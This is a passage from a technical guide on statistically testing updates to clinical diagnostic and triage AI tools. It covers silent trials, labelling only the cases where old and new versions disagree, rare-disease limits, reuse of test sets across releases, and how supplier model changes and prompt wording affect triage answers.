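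Clinicians can manage to review every negative flip. With ten emergency conditions, 625 cases of each and negative flips in 5% of cases, they would read about 310 flips, which would take around 52 hours at ten minutes each. To keep reviewers from excusing the candidate's mistakes, the developer can mix in positive flips and hide which version gave which answer.

Clinical review can't measure how common a fault is, or detect it if the test set contains no affected patients. Two clinicians may also disagree about whether a flip matters. Adu Bonsu suggests restricting the model's use if doubt remains after the review and no more cases are available. That works for groups that staff can identify beforehand, such as children or patients without laboratory results, but not for people with undiagnosed lupus, because nobody knows they have it when they open the app.

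## Running the new version silently and labelling only the disagreements

Test sets hold few patients with any one rare disease, but a tool in use sees new patients every day. A developer can run the candidate on those patients in the background while users see only the incumbent's output. If the candidate misses a heart attack, nobody acts on the mistake. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list several names for this, including "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation". It works as follows:

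1. Freeze the candidate and its decision threshold, and write down the tolerances and the length of the trial.
2. Connect the candidate to the incumbent's live data, and store its outputs where users and clinicians can't see them.
3. For each case, record what each version received, what it returned and any error.
4. Check every day for missing inputs, failed runs and sudden changes in how often the versions disagree.
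5. Obtain diagnoses from people who haven't seen the candidate's output, and compare the versions.
6. After any change to the candidate, repeat the trial on new patients.

### What live cases reveal

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from infants' kidney ultrasound scans which children will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 on scans held back from its original data. On new patients in a silent trial it was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new scans to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A test on stored scans could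 not have found this fault, because they were all in the same format.

Live data can also arrive late or incomplete. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, silently ran a model that predicts gut infection with *Clostridioides difficile* during 26,864 hospital stays in Michigan. The model failed to run on 10 of 356 days. The team later rebuilt the inputs for the same stays from the hospital's research database, the usual source of stored test cases. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and stored versions at least once. The AUROC was 0.783 on the stored data and 0.767 on the live data, a gap that could be due to chance. Differences in medication histories seemed to matter most. Replacing the live histories with the stored ones raised the AUROC by 0.018 in the first half of the trial.

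When both versions use the same inputs, a fault in the data feed affects both. An update that needs a new input is at greater risk. If the update adds laboratory results, as in the emergency department model that Siddappa and colleagues simulated, the stored records may include results that arrived hours after the tool would have made its prediction. A silent run shows how many patients have results in time for the prediction.

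*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and found that silent trials vary in method and follow no standard. It cites a review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found wide differences in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance.

The trials also had different purposes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that compared predicted and actual lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project in which staff reviewed the hidden outputs afterwards and used them to choose settings and prepare safety documents. Each trial tested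 a single system, but a developer comparing two versions can use the same set-up and will need fewer diagnoses.

### Why agreements need no diagnosis

For each case, let *D* be the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. *D* is 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 otherwise. Let *A* be 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Two matching outputs are both right or both wrong, so *D* = *D* × *A* whatever the true diagnosis, and

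change in error rate = average of *D* = average of (*D* × *A*).

Since *D* always lies between −1 and 1, the size of this average can't exceed the average of *A*, which is the disagreement rate, ρ:

|change in error rate| ≤ ρ.

If the two versions disagree on 60 of 10,000 cases, their accuracy across all 10,000 differs by at most 0.6 percentage points. The developer can calculate this limit without confirming any diagnoses. If some errors do more harm than others, the limit is the disagreement rate, ρ, times the harm of the worst error. If a missed emergency counts as ten units of harm and a minor error as one, the same 60 disagreements could add as much as 0.06 units per case, equivalent to six extra minor errors per 100 patients.

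Balachandran built a two-stage procedure on this bound. The first stage counts disagreements among live cases, without using any diagnoses, and keeps an upper limit on ρ that allows for chance. If that limit falls below the tolerance, the candidate passes.

Otherwise the second stage begins. The program randomly selects disagreements for diagnosis, each with a known probability, and weights each diagnosed case by one divided by that probability. Suppose the versions disagree on 500 of 10,000 cases and the developer labels half of those. If 110 of the labelled cases are negative flips, 130 are positive flips and both versions are wrong on the other ten, the estimated change in the error rate is 2 × (110 − 130) / 10,000, a fall of 0.4 percentage points. The procedure passes the candidate once the upper limit on the change is below the tolerance, and raises an alarm once the lower limit is above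 zero. An update with a small real loss within the tolerance can therefore either pass or raise an alarm, depending on which limit crosses its threshold first.

### Checking the results every day

A developer who watches a silent trial will be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks clear, which inflates the error rate of an ordinary test. If the developer tests at the 5% level ten times as data accumulate and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

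Balachandran's procedure avoids this by using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. For each proposed value of the change in error rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value as each case comes in. If the value is correct, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting lasts. The procedure can therefore discard a value once the gambler betting against it reaches $20, even if the developer checks after every patient. The resulting interval is wider than a single planned test would give.

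### How many diagnoses this saves

The earlier non-inferiority test took about 250 cases, 10% of them discordant. If the versions disagree only on the discordant cases, about 25 of the 250 need a diagnosis. In general, labelling only the disagreements multiplies the number of diagnoses needed by roughly ρ, the share of cases on which the versions disagree. Balachandran proved that no procedure with the same guarantees can do fundamentally better.

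He tested the procedure on 785 pairs of image, text and document classifiers, replaying their cases as more than 14,000 streams. The main results used a tolerance of one percentage point:

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Benign updates that passed with no labels | 56% of 1,672 trials |
| Median labels for benign updates with disagreement above 1% | 327, against 2,906 when labelling every case |
| Losses of two points or more detected within 5,000 cases | 651 of 660 |
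| False alarms on updates that did no harm | 0 of 2,406 |

The 56% depends heavily on the kind of update. Most of the benign updates were slight, such as storing the model's weights less precisely or refitting only its last layer, and they typically changed far fewer than 1% of outputs. Retraining a whole network can change far more, as it did with Yan and colleagues' image classifiers, and so can an ordinary version update like the one to the lung nodule software. Such updates would rarely pass the first stage, so developers of diagnostic tools should expect to need labels.

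A change that sounds harmless can also greatly reduce accuracy. In Balachandran's tests, one form of compression made the two versions disagree on 15% of cases and cut accuracy by 14 points, and the procedure flagged the change.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the output alone determines the score. Suppose both versions flag a patient, but the incumbent gives a risk of 51% and the candidate 95%. These outputs count equally towards sensitivity, but not towards a measure of calibration. Balachandran extends the bound to scores like calibration by replacing the disagreement rate with the average difference between the two outputs, multiplied by a constant. He excludes free text that a person or another model judges. The method can therefore test a chatbot's choice between three urgency levels, but not how helpful its explanation is.

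The mix of patients must also stay broadly the same during the trial. When Balachandran made the data change in sudden bursts, the 95% interval missed the moving average it was tracking in 16% of streams. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced this to 6.5% of intervals. None of the data were medical, so nobody has shown how well the procedure works during a winter flu season or with a new scanner.

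Developers can choose which cases to label based on the two versions' outputs, but the choice must not depend on whether the patient turned out to be ill. Investigating disagreements only after a complaint breaks this rule, as does relying on whichever users report back.

### A trial on heart monitors

Medtronic, which makes implanted heart monitors, has tested disagreement-only labelling. Its implant sends a recording when it detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a neural network screens out false alarms. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) describes running the old and new networks on 4,302 recordings. The networks disagreed on 307, and experts reviewed only those, 93% fewer than a full review would have required.

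To estimate the new version's sensitivity, the researchers started from the old version's known sensitivity and adjusted it:

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + (*g* − *l*) / *P*,

where *g* is the number of true cases that only the new version caught, *l* the number that only the old one caught, and *P* the total number of true cases. They calculated specificity in the same way. As a check, experts labelled every recording in a second set of 1,372 from other patients.

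| | Disagreements only | Full review of second set |
|---|---|---|
| New version's sensitivity | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| New version's specificity | 87.5% (83.9–92.0%) | 88.9% (86.2–91.2%) |
| Old version's specificity | 72.7% (assumed) | 81.4% (measured) |

The estimates for the new version match well, but the assumed specificity of the old version was almost nine points below the measured one. The implied gain in specificity is therefore about 15 points in the first set and 7.5 in the second. The researchers also had to assume that 61.5% of the recordings were true cases. A developer can check these assumptions without any labels by counting the old version's rejections. Together, they imply that it should have rejected about 1,240 of the 4,302 recordings, but it rejected 1,390, so at least one assumption was wrong for these patients.

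For a release decision, the developer can calculate the change in sensitivity, (*g* − *l*) / *P*, without assuming a value for the old version's sensitivity. The calculation still requires *P*, the number of patients who have the condition, which is hard to find for a rare disease.

### Why low disagreement does not protect rare diseases

Suppose 100,000 people use a symptom checker, 100 of them have lupus, and the two versions disagree on 100 users. The disagreement rate is 0.1%, far below a tolerance of one percentage point, so the candidate passes without anyone confirming a diagnosis. But those 100 users could be the 100 people with lupus. If the incumbent recognised all of them and the candidate recognises none, recall for lupus falls from 100% to zero while overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

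For a disease that affects a share *q* of users, the largest possible loss of recall is ρ / *q*, up to 100%.

| Share of users with the disease | Largest possible loss if versions disagree on 0.1% | Disagreement rate needed to rule out a loss above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10 points | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 100 points | 0.005% |

To show that the disagreement rate is below 0.005%, a developer would need about 60,000 consecutive cases without a disagreement, and almost no update that changes anything useful would pass this test.

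Counting only the disagreements that involve the disease gives a tighter limit on how many cases the candidate could have lost. The candidate can lose a lupus case only if the incumbent lists lupus and the candidate doesn't. If that happens to three of the 100,000 users, the candidate has lost at most three of the 100 lupus patients, and the developer knows this without diagnosing anyone. This count also works for tools that list eight diseases, where the two versions' lists will often differ in some unimportant entry. However, symptom checkers suggest lupus to many people who don't have it. A harmless update might remove it for 300 users, and the developer would then have to find out which of them have lupus.

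Diagnosing those 300 users would reveal every lupus case the candidate lost. To calculate the percentage lost, the developer also needs the total number of users with lupus, and the two versions may have agreed on most of them. Estimating that total from published figures on how common lupus is may be misleading, because people who open a symptom checker are more likely to be ill than the general population.

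Balachandran's procedure can give separate verdicts for slices, but the guarantee covers only slices that the developer can identify from the input, such as a region or language. These would include users over 65 or with chest pain, but not users with undiagnosed lupus.

### When the candidate would have asked other questions

A silent trial is simple for software that reads scans, since both versions can read the same scan. It is harder for a symptom checker, which chooses its questions, because the user answers only those the current version asks. If only the new version would have asked about a stiff neck, the record contains no answer, and the developer can't tell what the new version would have asked next or concluded. Entering "unknown" for the missing answer tests the new version on an interview it would never have conducted, which can create disagreements that would not occur in use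 and hide others that would.

Researchers have studied the same problem for medical tests that doctors order one at a time. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023) sets out what an evaluation would have to reconstruct: each test the new method would have chosen, the result, and the prediction it would have made on stopping. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, give two conditions under which old records are enough:

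- The old method must sometimes have collected everything the new one would ask for.
- Whether it did so must depend only on information recorded for everyone, such as age.

When both conditions hold, the developer can give extra weight to the records that contain the answers. If the current version asked one in ten users aged 30 about a facial rash, each of those interviews counts ten times.

Symptom checkers usually meet neither condition. Many of them always ask the same next question after the same answers, so the records never include some of the interviews the new version would conduct, no matter how many records there are. The choice of question also depends on earlier answers that only some users gave.

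Rarely asked questions create another bias. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of spinal fluid tests for Alzheimer's disease, which doctors perform mainly on high-risk patients. With few past results, a model's predictions after the test are uncertain, so a simple score underrates how informative the test is. Their method separates uncertainty due to scarce data from uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, which reduced the bias on both artificial and real datasets. Without such a correction, a candidate that asks a useful new question could look worse than it is.

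A more direct solution is to collect the missing answers. After the incumbent has shown its result, the tool can ask a random sample of users to answer a few more questions chosen by the candidate. The extra answers can't affect the advice already given. This takes users' time, and some will refuse or answer differently after seeing a suggested diagnosis. Simulated patients can answer any question immediately, but their answers are only as realistic as the symptom data behind them.

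### Late diagnoses and patients nobody tests

Even when the developer knows which cases to label, the patients may not have a diagnosis yet. Dolin and colleagues note that true labels for a tool in use are often late, expensive or unavailable. In the kidney study, the reference answer was whether the child eventually had surgery, and doctors may follow these children for several years. A developer who releases an update every three months can't wait that long. Using only the diagnoses available so far over-represents patients with obvious symptoms, whom doctors diagnose sooner and both versions probably recognise.

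*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome in silent trials, one correlated with the outcome that matters. For lupus, that could be an antibody test or a referral to a specialist. Such outcomes are imperfect, partly because a doctor may order the test after seeing the current version's suggestion.

The incumbent's influence on who gets scanned can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose 100 patients have a pulmonary embolism. The incumbent flags 80 of them, and scans confirm all 80 clots. Doctors suspect a clot in only five of the other 20 and scan them, so 15 clots go unrecorded. The candidate would have flagged 70 of the first 80 and 16 of the other 20, including four of the five whom doctors scanned. It would therefore have flagged 86 patients with clots to the incumbent's 80, but only 74 of those 86 have a recorded clot.

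| | Clots caught, all patients | Clots caught, recorded patients |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 85 (94%) |
| Candidate | 86 of 100 (86%) | 74 of 85 (87%) |

The candidate is six points better but looks seven points worse because its output is hidden, so nobody scans the patients whom only the candidate would have flagged.

Studies without a visible incumbent can miss cases too. In the Michigan trial, only patients whose doctors suspected an infection and ordered a test could count as infected. All of Medtronic's recordings came from episodes the implant had already detected, so the study did not cover episodes the implant missed.

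Successful treatment also distorts the record. If the current version warns of sepsis and staff treat the patient in time, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis. The correct warning then counts as a false alarm, and a new version that gave no warning counts as right. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of feedback made successful models appear to get worse.

To correct for selective testing, the developer can offer the same diagnostic test to a random sample of patients on whom the two versions disagree, whichever version flagged them. Balachandran's rule allows this because the choice of patients depends on the outputs and on chance. If the test is risky or invasive, such as a CT scan, clinicians who don't know which version flagged the patient can review the records instead, but they may not be able to settle every case.

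Offering a test to patients whom only the candidate flagged means acting on its hidden output, so the trial is no longer silent for them and may need their consent. The developer should decide beforehand what happens when only the candidate advises emergency care. If a clinician reviews those cases immediately, some patients may get help they would not have received under the incumbent. Their diagnoses still count in the comparison, but their later outcomes no longer show how they would have fared without that help.

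## Reusing the same test cases over many releases

Confirmed cases are so scarce that a developer who releases an update every three months has to test many versions on the same patients. The developer learns from each result and favours versions that happen to suit those patients, so the scores become too high. Small permitted losses also add up if each version is compared only with the one before it, even when every test is accurate.

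### Choosing the winner on the test cases

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates, all exactly as good as the incumbent, and compares each with it on 500 cases. In each comparison, exactly one of the two is correct on 10% of the cases. The typical chance error is then about 1.4 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 candidates will appear 2.6 points better than the incumbent on average, and this apparent gain will vanish on new patients. The effect is smaller when the candidates resemble one another and larger when the test set is smaller. The same bias led to harmful candidates being accepted in the search that Zhang and colleagues simulated.

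A developer who trains only one candidate per release can carry out the same search over months by adjusting the model after each test until it gets the failed cases right.

BRIDGE, Sunaryono's release rule, counters this bias by rotating three parts of the data so that it never tests a candidate on the cases used to choose it. Each part has 600 labelled cases in the standard setting. The program pools the three comparisons with the incumbent, resamples them 20,000 times (the bootstrap method) and accepts the update if at least 95% of the resampled gains exceed a margin of half a point. It then uses all 1,800 cases to choose the version to release, which may differ from the versions it tested.

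The study counts an accepted update as a false improvement if it does no better than the version it replaces on cases set aside from the start. Under the naive rule, which accepts any gain, 38% to 64% of accepted gains of half a point or less were false, depending on the collection of datasets. At most 4% of gains above two points were false.

Ignoring small, uncertain gains seems to matter more than using separate cases for choosing and judging. On 11 new datasets, a rule that chose and judged on the same cases, but kept the bootstrap limit and the margin, had a false-improvement rate of 2.7%. BRIDGE's rate was 1.1%, and chance could explain the difference.

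On the 12 retrospective clinical tasks, false improvements fell from 20.0% with the naive rule to 0% with BRIDGE when updates were scored by net benefit, which in this test counted one true positive as worth four false positives. When updates were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, the naive rule's rate was already only 0.3%, and BRIDGE's was 0.4%. The tasks came from only six sources, and when Sunaryono treated each source as a single observation, the reduction under net benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks, using a different measure, had failed to meet its own criterion.

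BRIDGE rejects many useful updates. Among updates that gained more than half a point, it released 34% to 80% as many as the naive rule did, with the highest share on the clinical tasks. A simpler rule, which chooses an update on two thirds of the cases and tests it on the rest, produced false improvements about as rarely as BRIDGE but accepted only 41 updates per 100 clinical decisions, compared with 50 for BRIDGE.

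Because BRIDGE evaluates one overall measure, a developer still needs separate tests for each disease. Each trial also covered only one decision, so the study doesn't show how well the rule works when a developer uses the same cases for ten updates in a row.

### How permitted losses add up

Suppose a triage tool sends 90% of heart attack patients to emergency care, and the developer allows each update to lose up to two percentage points compared with the previous version. If ten updates in a row each lose one point, all of them are within the limit, but the tool now sends only 80% of these patients to emergency care and misses twice as many as it did at the start.

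The table gives each update's chance of passing a non-inferiority test on 6,200 heart attacks, assuming that 10% of cases are discordant in every comparison.

| Update | Sensitivity | Loss against previous version | Chance of passing | Loss against original | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 point | 80% | 1 point | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 1 point | 80% | 2 points | 5% |
| 3 | 87% | 1 point | 80% | 3 points | Below 0.01% |
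| 10 | 80% | 1 point | 80% | 10 points | Practically zero |

A developer who compares each candidate only with its predecessor would need about 12 or 13 attempts to get ten such releases. Also comparing each candidate with the original would usually stop the second update and almost certainly the third. Without that comparison, a larger test set would make the decline more likely to continue, because more cases make it easier to confirm that a one-point loss is within the tolerance. In a slice of 20 lupus cases, a one-point loss is a fifth of a case, so testing any single release would not reveal it.

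Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when each trial shows only that a new drug is not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software. Their simulated developer kept proposing new versions, and six policies decided which to approve:

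- Approve everything.
- Never update.
- Compare each candidate with the previous approved version only.
- Compare it with the original only.
- Compare it with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 time steps.
- Do the same, but allow more approvals after the software has shown a real improvement.

A candidate passed a comparison if it improved sensitivity or specificity and lost no more than five points on either. The table shows average sensitivity over 50 runs. Specificity was nearly the same.

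| Policy | Slow decline, final version | Rise, then swings, final version | Large steady gains, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Previous version only | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Original only | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| All approved versions, limited errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Same, with reward for improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

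In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Comparing only with the previous version let almost nine of these updates through and reduced sensitivity by about seven points. In the second simulation, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved. The comparison with the original failed in this case because, once the software had improved, an update much worse than the previous version could still beat the original.

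Comparing each proposed update with every approved version worked in both simulations, but delayed good updates. When each proposal was four points better than the last approved version on both measures, sensitivity averaged 1.4 to 1.8 points lower over the run under the two cautious policies than under the policy that used only the previous version for comparison. Sensitivity reached the same level by the end, so the delay matters most to patients who use the tool before then.

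These policies assume that patients stay broadly the same and that newly labelled cases arrive at every step, typically several hundred in the simulations. When Feng and colleagues simulated changes in the patients that kept switching which of two versions was better, the first cautious policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Over the whole run, the gap was only about 2.5 percentage points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that adjusts how readily it approves updates based on recent results, and can withhold predictions when every version looks unreliable. Withholding predictions is more suitable when a clinician can make the decision instead than when patients use the tool alone at home.

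Even if the patient population stays the same, no approval policy can limit errors forever without rejecting many good updates. The 2019 study therefore suggests a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A developer of diagnostic software could rerun all the earlier versions during that review, which would require keeping them in working order.

### An error budget for one test set

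Developers may be unable to obtain new test cases for every update. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to test a series of updates on the same cases while limiting the chance of approving even one unacceptable update.

In a simulation with no protection against the effects of reusing test cases, the original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes on one set of 100 cases and learned only whether each had passed. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed the model further in the same direction. Using an ordinary test at the 10% significance level each time, the developer approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

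Under the new procedure, the developer also learns only whether each update passed. The second update can take two forms, depending on whether the first passed, the third can take four, and so on. A series of 15 updates therefore has 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible versions, although the developer will build only 15 of them. A Bonferroni correction would divide the permitted error rate by 32,767, which makes the test very strict.

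The procedure divides the permitted error rate among the updates and reuses the share of any update that passes. In the simulations, 80% of that share went to the test of the next update. If that update failed, 80% of the remainder went to the one after it. This doesn't raise the overall risk, because approving an update that deserves approval is not an error, so its share is still available.

The procedure can also account for how similar the updates are, since similar models tend to score well by chance on the same cases. In its most powerful form, the developer specifies exactly, in advance, a series of hypothetical updates, such as retraining on all the data collected so far with fixed settings. The program runs these on the test cases without revealing the results. The more closely the real updates resemble the hypothetical ones, the less strict the test has to be.

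In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, most of them improvements, an average of two updates passed under the Bonferroni correction. Recycling the budget raised this to 4.5, and adding the hypothetical updates raised it to 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the full procedure and 0.75 with Bonferroni. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller. In that test, the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, and the test set contained 500 admissions.

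The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The test cases are a random sample of the patients who will use the tool.
- The developer fixes the number of updates and the initial division of the budget in advance.
- Nothing about the test cases reaches the people who build the model except whether each update passed.

The last condition conflicts with having clinicians read every negative flip. If the clinicians tell the development team that the candidate missed a patient with a stiff neck, the team can repair that fault, but it also learns about a test case. A safe arrangement is to have clinicians outside the team read the flips and report only a verdict. If a fault is serious enough to explain, the developer can give the case to the team and replace it with a new one in the test set.

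The procedure can use any definition of an acceptable update, including one with separate limits for each disease. However, it doesn't add evidence about small subgroups, such as a disease with only 20 test cases, and a stricter test makes it harder for an update to pass.

### How much overfitting to expect

The developer in the 75% simulation was trying to exploit the test set, and ordinary developers may do much less damage. The best evidence comes from public image collections that researchers have used to compare models for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two of these collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Yadav and Bottou found no overfitting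 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Mania and colleagues explain this partly by the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. When models make the same mistakes, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one also overstates the accuracy of the others, so the comparison between them stays fair. They calculate that taking this similarity into account quadruples the number of models that researchers can safely test on the same images, if they choose the models without looking at the results.

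This is reassuring for a developer with a large test set and one overall score, but much less so for accuracy on single diseases. The ImageNet test had 50,000 images, and chance errors are ten times as large with 500 cases and 50 times as large with 20. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it recognises lupus in 18 of the same 20 patients has learned little about how it will perform on other people with lupus. Similarity between versions also doesn't prevent bio-creep, because accuracy can decline slowly over a series of versions that each differ little from the last.

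### When the test cases change too

Replacing old cases with new ones limits overfitting and keeps the test up to date, but scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. If a tool scored 0.60 on last year's patients and its new version scores 0.80 on this year's, the new version may be better or this year's patients may be easier to diagnose.

Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate the two explanations. The researchers work at the FDA. Let *S*(*M*|*D*) be the score of model *M* on test set *D*, with 0 for the old model and test set and 1 for the new ones. Then

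learning = *S*(*M*₁|*D*₁) − *S*(*M*₀|*D*₁),

potential = *S*(*M*₀|*D*₀) − *S*(*M*₀|*D*₁).

Learning is how much better the new model does than the old one on the new cases. Potential is how much worse the old model does on the new cases than on the old ones, and is negative if it does better. The change in the reported score is learning minus potential.

Retention is the new model's score on older test sets. With several of them, it is a weighted average:

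retention = Σ *w*ᵥ × *S*(*M*_V|*D*ᵥ), for *v* = 0 to *V* − 1,

where *V* is the number of the current version and the weights *w*ᵥ add up to one. Each weight is proportional to e^(−0.5*t*), where *t* is how many updates separate that test set from the most recent of the old ones. With three old sets, the newest counts for 51%, the next for 31% and the oldest for 19%.

The table extends a toy example from the paper in which the reported score rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The last two rows are new.

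| What happened | Old model, old cases | Old model, new cases | New model, new cases | New model, old cases (retention) | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cases got easier | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.20 |
| The model got better | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0 |
| The model got worse, but the cases got much easier | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
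| The model improved on new patients and got worse on old ones | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0 |

In the third row, the update is a regression even though the reported score rises by 20 points. Running the old model on the new cases is enough to reveal this. Finding the loss in the fourth row requires running the new model on the old cases. That loss matters if patients like those in the old cases still use the tool.

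Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on models that classify chest X-rays. They updated each model four times while gradually changing the mix of patients, which they defined by the image collection and the type of X-ray equipment. Each step used 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease, and they averaged the results over 25 repetitions.

When one group of patients gradually replaced another, the models' scores and retention stayed fairly stable, and learning closely followed potential. When the researchers repeated the test but trained only the last layer of the network, the score fell gradually. Learning never reached potential, but retention stayed stable, so the models were failing to adapt to the new patients and had not forgotten the old ones.

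In the third simulation, the patient population changed faster, moving through three groups. The score was highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, so the high score probably owed more to easier cases than to a better model. At the next update a new group arrived and the score fell, although learning and retention both rose, so a developer who looked only at the score would have preferred the wrong update.

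All three measures used the AUROC across all patients, but a developer can also calculate them for each slice that has enough cases. Retention gives the oldest cases the least weight, which could hide a slow decline. It is therefore safer to report the score on each old test set separately, next to the original version's score on the same cases.

### What each remedy costs

Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, give formulas for the size of a test set. To measure one version's accuracy to within ε, with a chance δ of being further off, a developer needs

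*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

cases. Testing *T* versions on a fresh set each time takes *T* × ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²) in total. The table applies this approach to ten versions, with a margin of five points and a 5% chance that any of the ten results is further off. The figures for a reused set come from counting every version the developer might build in response to earlier results.

| Arrangement | Confirmed cases | Main drawback |
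|---|---|---|
| Locked set, used for one version only | 740 | The other nine versions go untested |
| One set for all ten, pass or fail reported | 2,100 | Developers don't learn what failed |
| Fresh set for each version | 12,000 | Needs 1,200 new cases per release |
| One set for all ten, exact scores reported | 18,400 | Developers can tune the model to the set |

These are worst-case figures, and a paired comparison usually needs fewer cases. The ranking of the options is more useful than the exact numbers. Hiding the details of the results requires no new patients and removes the need for most of the cases. In the worst case, reporting exact scores every time would require more cases than collecting ten fresh test sets, although evidence from image collections suggests that developers rarely come close to that worst case.

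The ease.ml/meter system built by Hubis and colleagues limits feedback by encrypting the test cases so that only the people who label them can read them, and by showing developers one of five signals for the degree of overfitting. It requests a new test set when it can no longer guarantee the result. Adding an error budget to such a system takes little extra work beyond the planning, and recycling the budget lets more good updates pass.

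As a compromise, a developer can replace part of the test set at each release, such as 240 of 1,200 cases. A candidate that beats the incumbent on the old cases but not on the new ones has probably overfitted to the old ones. This check is weak, because if exactly one of the two versions is correct on 10% of cases, the candidate's lead would have to differ by at least about 4.5 percentage points between the old and new cases to stand out from chance.

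For common conditions, a developer can keep two sets of test cases. Its engineers may study every failure in the first set. A separate team runs only the final candidate on the second set, compares it with both the version in use and the original version, and reports whether it passed. Cases retired from the second set can move to the first. The team should also log each use of the second set. The FDA already recommends that makers of radiology detection software submit a history of how they collected and used their test data.

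If a disease has only 20 confirmed cases, there are too few to divide between finding faults and final testing. The developer can reserve all 20 for the final test and find and repair faults using simulated patients or vignettes, which are easier to replace. If a loss of accuracy on the real cases leads to a repair, the same 20 cases can confirm that the fault is gone, but they no longer fairly measure how well the tool recognises the disease in other patients.

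## Testing tools built on general-purpose language models

Some triage and diagnostic tools use a general-purpose language model supplied by another company, which can change or retire the model on its own schedule. A small edit to the developer's instructions can affect how the tool handles every condition at once. The model can also give different answers for the same patient from run to run.

### Changes by the supplier

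In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues measured how updating a base model affects the tools built on it. They adapted open models to particular tasks, then repeated the adaptation on each model's successor. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.7% with Meta's Llama 1 to 72.9% with Llama 2, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong. When the models summarised conversations, the average score also rose slightly, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Any rewording can change such a score a little, so many of those losses may be trivial.

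Their remedy is to train the new model to imitate the old one on cases the new one gets wrong, which requires detailed access to both. Developers who use a model only through its supplier's service usually lack that access, so they can only test the new model and adjust the instructions they give it.

A model's name may not identify its version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its Codex and ChatGPT Work products kept the July versions under the same names. A test record that gives only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not show which version the developer tested.

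### Edits to the instructions

A developer might add a line to the instructions telling the model to answer with a letter from A to D, so that the software can read the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this change on a description of an asthma attack, with 25 runs per model in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it answered in its own words, but in only four when it had to choose a letter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 25 runs to none, while two Claude models chose emergency care every time in both formats.

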